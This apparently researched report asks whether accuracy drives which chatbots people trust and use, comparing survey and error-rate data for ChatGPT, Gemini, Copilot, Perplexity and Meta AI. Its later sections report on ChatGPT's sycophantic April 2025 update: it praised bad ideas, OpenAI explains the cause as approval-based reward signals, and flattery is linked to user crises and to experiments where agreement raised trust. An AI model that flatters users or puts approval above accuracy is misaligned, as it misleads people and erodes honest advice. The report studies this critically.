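| Meta AI | 12% | −4 | 46% | 26% | −9 |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini shrinks from 11 points to four, and its lead over Copilot from 17 points to two. The three are practically level in net trust. Meta AI is the exception. Nearly half of respondents knew it, but more of them distrusted it than trusted it.

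The correction may overstate trust in the less familiar brands, because people who have heard of them probably follow technology more closely than average and may trust it more. The estimates for the smallest brands are also too imprecise to be useful. About 7% of respondents had heard of Claude and 3% trusted it, but because both figures are rounded, the share of those who had heard of it and trusted it could be anywhere from 33% to 54%.

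ChatGPT was the most used AI tool in all six countries, even in Britain, where more people distrusted it than trusted it.

### Error rates of four chatbots

The EBU tested news answers from four of these products at about the same time. It found significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, twice the rate of any other chatbot. The table shows the EBU's results beside the Reuters Institute's figures. The last row uses the EBU's counts of factual errors, which exclude misquotation.

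| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of it | 73% | 50% | 32% | 6% |
| Use it weekly | 22% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Trust it | 29% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| Answers with any significant issue | 36% | 76% | 37% | 30% |
| Answers with a significant sourcing issue | 24% | 72% | 15% | 15% |
| Answers with a significant factual error | 20% | 14% | 18% | 16% |

Gemini has the worst record when sourcing is counted, but the best on factual accuracy alone. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page. In 54%, it credited a source wrongly or in a way that nobody could check, which no other chatbot did in more than 4% of answers. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited several points to CBC News but linked only to other organisations.

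The EBU suspects that its instruction to use each broadcaster's material contributed to this. Among answers that included a direct quote, 20% of Gemini's had a significant problem with one, compared with 4% of Copilot's. When the EBU counted facts and quotations together, each of the four chatbots had significant problems in 18% to 22% of its answers.

The six-point gap between Gemini and ChatGPT on facts is probably too large to be chance, since the journalists graded about 675 answers from each. Copilot's and Perplexity's rates aren't clearly different from ChatGPT's.

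Four products are too few to prove much about how people choose. The rank correlation between use and accuracy is −0.4, on a scale from −1 (one order reverses the other) to 1 (the orders match). It is the same whether accuracy means freedom from any significant issue or only from factual errors. But four products can be ranked in only 24 orders, and nine of those would give −0.4 or lower. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. Still, Perplexity did well on every measure and hardly anyone used it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that accuracy decides which chatbot people use.

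### A second test, with consumer questions

The British consumer organisation Which? tested chatbots in September 2025 with 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to see a professional when necessary. The combined scores out of 100 were 71 for Perplexity, 69 for Gemini, 68 for Copilot, 64 for ChatGPT and 55 for Meta AI.

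Of the four chatbots that the EBU also tested, ChatGPT came last, as it had on factual errors. Yet it was by far the most popular. Andrew Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*, Which?'s article about the test, that almost half of the AI users in a survey of 4,189 British adults used ChatGPT.

The scores aren't error rates, because an answer could lose marks for a missing warning without saying anything false. Which? reports that Perplexity also came first for accuracy alone, but doesn't give the accuracy scores. The one-point gap between Gemini and Copilot means little with only 40 questions.

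Single answers were a poor guide to the overall ranking. One question asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it, so Meta AI, which had the worst overall score, did better on this question than ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. On a question about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which had the best overall score, both linked to companies that charge high fees for something the government does free.

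OpenAI responded by recommending that people select ChatGPT's search tool when researching products. That may well improve the answers, but someone who just types a question gets whatever the default settings produce.

### How Gemini gained users

The Reuters Institute had asked about most of the same brands in spring 2024. The last column below gives weekly users as a share of the people who had heard of each brand.

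| | Have heard of it, 2024 and 2025 | Use it weekly, 2024 and 2025 | Weekly users, among those who have heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54%, 73% | 11%, 22% | 20%, 30% |
| Gemini | 17%, 50% | 4%, 11% | 24%, 22% |
| Meta AI | 14%, 46% | 3%, 9% | 21%, 20% |
| Copilot | 15%, 32% | 4%, 6% | 27%, 19% |

Weekly use of Gemini and the share of people who had heard of it both nearly tripled in a year, so greater recognition alone could explain the growth in use. Some of that recognition may have come from use, as people came across Gemini in a Google product or saw a colleague using it.

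The share of people who knew ChatGPT rose by about a third while weekly use doubled, so a larger share of those who knew it were using it every week. By 2025, about 1.5 times as many people knew ChatGPT as knew Gemini, and those who knew ChatGPT were about 1.4 times as likely to use it weekly as those who knew Gemini were to use Gemini. Recognition explains only a little more than half of ChatGPT's two-to-one lead in weekly use.

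ChatGPT was still far ahead in use in the United States in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used it, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. They didn't ask about Perplexity.

Those shares add up to well over twice the 49% who had used any chatbot, so the average user had tried more than two. At most about 5% of adults had used a chatbot but not ChatGPT. If people answered the questions consistently, at least 19% of adults had used both Gemini and ChatGPT, out of the 24% who had used Gemini. Most Gemini users had evidently added it to ChatGPT or kept both, but figures for "ever use" don't show which one they relied on more.

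### Brand trust in 2026

The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing", which covers a company's conduct as well as its product's accuracy. *The AI Trust Report* (Nick Laughlin, 2026) gives the American results for ten leading AI brands. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust fell for seven, including OpenAI (by 2.2 points) and Perplexity (by 5.4 points). It rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and by 6 points for Gemini, the only brand with a substantial gain.

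| March–April 2026, US | Trust it | Distrust it | No opinion | Trust it, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

OpenAI makes the most used chatbot but ranks second from last in trust when people without an opinion are excluded. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was +18, about twice OpenAI's but below Gemini's +23. Even so, nearly twice as many Americans used ChatGPT as Gemini.

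Gemini is the best example of a chatbot whose accuracy and trust rose together. The BBC found significant accuracy problems in 46% of the Gemini answers it reviewed in December 2024 and 25% about six months later, the largest improvement among the four chatbots reviewed. Google's models later led some factual benchmarks.

But the gains were very uneven, whereas a better model should have raised trust in most countries. Net trust in Gemini rose by 31 points in Vietnam and 29 in Brazil, but by only three in Australia and less than one in Canada. In Japan, where Gemini caught up with ChatGPT in net trust, Nick Laughlin credits the reputation of Google Search, the most trusted brand Morning Consult tracks there. Japanese people may have extended their trust in Google Search to Gemini.

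Perplexity and Anthropic fit less well with a link between accuracy and trust. Perplexity had the fewest significant issues in the EBU's test and scored highest in the Which? test, but trust in it then fell. An Anthropic model had the best net score when Artificial Analysis launched its factual benchmark in November 2025, but a few months later nearly three quarters of Americans had no opinion of the company.

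### Early entry, price, placement and habit

None of these pollsters reports asking people why they chose one chatbot over another or why they switched, so the evidence on motives is indirect.

ChatGPT's early start gave it a lead in recognition that it still had in 2025. But being early wasn't enough by itself. The Reuters Institute describes Perplexity and Anthropic as early AI firms too, and finds that they are barely known to much of the public. Gemini gained 33 points of recognition in one year with Google's backing.

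The broadcasters in the EBU's test used free versions of all four chatbots, so price can't explain much of the difference between them. Free access helps explain why so many people tried a chatbot, and why it costs them so little to use two.

Building a chatbot into a popular app, as Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, has clearer effects. In Argentina, where about three quarters of people use WhatsApp, 63% had heard of Meta AI and 24% used it at least weekly, which put it ahead of Gemini. Meta AI had about three quarters as many weekly users there as ChatGPT, compared with about two fifths across all six countries, so the result isn't explained by Argentines using AI more than people in the other five countries.

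Placement didn't work as well for Copilot, which Microsoft also builds into its own products. Its weekly use rose only from 4% to 6%, and it lost ground among people who knew it. People who already have a chatbot on their screen may still open ChatGPT instead.

Habit could explain why. When the Reuters Institute asked people in 2026 why they used chatbots for news, 24% said that chatbots were the first place they went for most things. The answer refers to chatbots in general, but people with this habit presumably have a particular one in mind. Such habits were far from universal in 2025, when about 45% of Americans in the institute's survey had tried ChatGPT and a third of those had used it only once or twice.

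Habit will matter more as fewer people start using chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 5% of Americans who didn't use chatbots thought it highly likely that they would start within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. A rival with a more accurate chatbot will therefore have to win over mainly existing chatbot users, nine in ten of whom use ChatGPT.

### The case for reliability

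People who care about accuracy may still be unable to tell which chatbot is more accurate, just as they would struggle to notice a single chatbot improving. If Gemini gets 14% of answers seriously wrong and ChatGPT 20%, as in the EBU's test, a user would have to check about 600 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, far more than anyone checks in ordinary use.

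People may also stop looking for a better chatbot once they find one that is good enough. The Reuters Institute applies the social scientist Herbert Simon's term for this, "satisficing", to how people judge AI answers in search. Reliability could then determine whether people use chatbots at all but have little influence on which one they choose. This would fit with the fact that some American non-users gave inaccuracy as a major reason for avoiding chatbots. It would also explain how ChatGPT could keep its lead with a middling error rate, as long as its answers remained good enough for most people.

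A chatbot's quality also depends on more than accuracy. The EBU and Which? tested questions that ask for information or advice, while about a quarter of ChatGPT messages ask for help with writing. ChatGPT may be better than its rivals at redrafting a letter or explaining algebra, and its users may have chosen it sensibly for those tasks. Quality doesn't justify choosing it for consumer questions, though, because Which? gave Perplexity the highest marks for relevance, clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy.

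If users notice large differences in quality, Meta AI should be at a disadvantage. It scored nine points below ChatGPT in Which?'s test, a bigger gap than any between the other chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's survey, respondents familiar with Meta AI trusted it much less than they trusted ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, yet it had more weekly users than Copilot. Meta AI is also the only brand in Morning Consult's survey that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about. Nick Laughlin attributes this to the prominence of Facebook and Meta, and those people can't be judging the chatbot's answers from their own use.

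## ChatGPT's model changes in 2025 and what users preferred

People may prefer one chatbot to another as much for its brand as for its answers. In 2025 OpenAI twice changed the model behind ChatGPT while keeping the same name and app. The April change made ChatGPT more flattering, and the August change made it less flattering and more accurate.

### The April update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising whatever they wrote. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April.

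OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In the last stage of training, the model answers sample prompts, and software scores the answers on several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

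An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. The frank answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4 if approval counts for 10% of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7 to 6 if approval counts for half.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the user data. It later called that the wrong decision.

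*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the flattering version stood out from the other candidates because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is rare evidence of how users behaved, since most research on trust records only what people say. But OpenAI hasn't published the size of the effect, and the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, which may partly explain why people came back.

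Users liked the update in the test but complained about it after release. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* suggests another explanation: the company paid too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy one compliment, but someone who gets a compliment for every idea, including the bad ones, learns that the compliments mean nothing. Users were also posting their conversations online, so others could see that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too.

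The rollback removed only some of the flattery. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the versions that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. With some of the flattery still in place, ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in late April to 700 million in early August, though the flattery may not have caused that growth.

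### Experiments on agreement and trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust a model more when it agrees with them. In two of the experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where readers decide who is in the wrong. The readers had blamed the person who described the dispute, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Each participant read a reply that either blamed the person or sided with them. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either approve or disapprove of their behaviour.

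The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were among people who got the agreeing model. The figures for imagined disputes come from the first of those two experiments.

| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
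| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

For trust in ability, participants rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the model was. Agreement therefore made the model seem more reliable as well as more likeable. If the Reddit readers' verdict counts as the right answer, participants rated the model that gave the wrong answer as more reliable. The effect was modest, at 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 7 in the live conversations.

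In the second experiment with imagined disputes, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Agreement raised trust in the adviser's ability by about 0.68 points, and the human label raised it by about 0.56. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought AI had written them, but the replies influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

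The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. According to the 2025 version of their paper, the disagreeing model in the live conversations was told to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have been reacting to harshness more than favoring agreement. Harshness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the disagreeing replies to imagined disputes imitated GPT-4o's usual style and the difference in trust was about the same.

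The paper's other main result is that 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. In a letter to *Science* that Simanaitis (2026) quotes, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned whether online comments and expert advice were the right human baseline. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots in several roles, such as adviser and editor. This dispute doesn't affect the results on trust, which compare participants with one another.

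Cheng and colleagues' experiments isolated the effect of agreement, but only asked people whether they would come back. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people did come back, after OpenAI had changed several things at once. Together, the results make it likely that agreement attracts users, at least until it becomes too obvious.

### GPT-5 and the protests

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which made far fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit flattery also fell, from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

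OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025 without a notice period, and complaints filled the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. The most common was about losing GPT-4o, according to Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). One user wrote that not everyone needs "a pro coding model" and that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, emotional nuance and roleplay. The complaints suggest that most people did not use ChatGPT for its accuracy, since they would otherwise have welcomed the change.

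Altman agreed within a day to bring back GPT-4o. Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". By 12 August every paying user could select GPT-4o again. Altman also promised to make GPT-5 warmer, though "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated*.

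### What people said they missed

Some of the protesters were grieving for a friend, as press coverage often portrayed them, but several studies of their posts found a wider range of complaints.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 27% of the forum posts it examined from after GPT-5's release complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. The published counts imply that about 30% of these complaints involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign, 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both, so about two thirds expressed neither.

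Emotional attachment may also vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found it in 78% of Japanese posts but 38% of English ones, in a sample of only 150 posts.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on earlier work about AI companions to describe the protests as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* argues that Altman and GPT-5's supporters pointed to users' emotional attachment to dismiss other criticism. Many critics said that GPT-5 performed badly or that they resented losing the choice of model. In the largest of these studies, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 15% of some 57,000 posts described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned how OpenAI had behaved and whether users could trust it.

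Some of the complaints about quality may have been accurate. The software that chooses between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models failed for part of launch day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman said that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI's average error rates also don't measure how well a model writes fiction.

VentureBeat describes a website that showed visitors pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked which they preferred. Hiding the labels kept resentment about losing GPT-4o from influencing their choices. The results visitors posted were split. Visitors chose whether to take part and share their results, so the test can't show what most users preferred, but it suggests that neither model was the obvious favourite.

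Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found that users ranked GPT-5 lower the more it reasoned. More reasoning generally raises scores on tests with known answers, so a model can become more accurate while users like its answers less.

### How many people wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This is the best evidence that the protesters were few, though 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report for late 2025 is about 800,000 people.

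The 0.1% also understates the demand, because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also made GPT-5's successors warmer in the intervening months and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so some users who liked GPT-4o may have switched because the newer models now had the warmth they had missed.

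Even 2% is a small share, which suggests that most paying users either preferred the newer models or didn't care enough to change the setting. Those who went back to GPT-4o are an exception to the idea that people use whatever is most convenient, because they changed the setting, and in some cases may have paid, to use a model that made more factual errors.

ChatGPT kept growing after GPT-5's release, from 700 million weekly users in August to 800 million by late 2025, so the protests didn't lead to a mass departure. But the totals are rounded, and they don't show whether ChatGPT would have grown faster with GPT-4o or whether existing users opened it less often.

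Despite the growth, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October, an internal alert about competition. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Accuracy, speed and the default setting

Few ChatGPT users looked for a better model before GPT-5. According to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quotes, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day before the launch, and 7% did soon afterwards. Among Plus subscribers, the share rose from 7% to 24%. Use rose because ChatGPT had started choosing the reasoning model for people, not because they had suddenly started to value careful reasoning.

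On ordinary prompts, o3 was no more accurate than GPT-4o, so users who stayed with GPT-4o hadn't necessarily made a mistake. But GPT-5's reasoning model was much more accurate than its fast one, so automatic switching between them gave many people more reliable answers.

In December OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and for subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. The Decoder, citing an unnamed source, reports that automatic switching had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting, and both explanations may be right. If the source is correct, some users preferred a quick answer to a slower one that was more likely to be right.

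These reactions don't show how much users value accuracy by itself, because GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in tone and speed, and users could not decline the switch. OpenAI could test this by giving a random group of users a model that makes fewer errors but is otherwise as similar as possible, and counting how many return over several months. It has published no such test. A short trial would not be enough. Users liked the flattering update in a short trial, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of its release.
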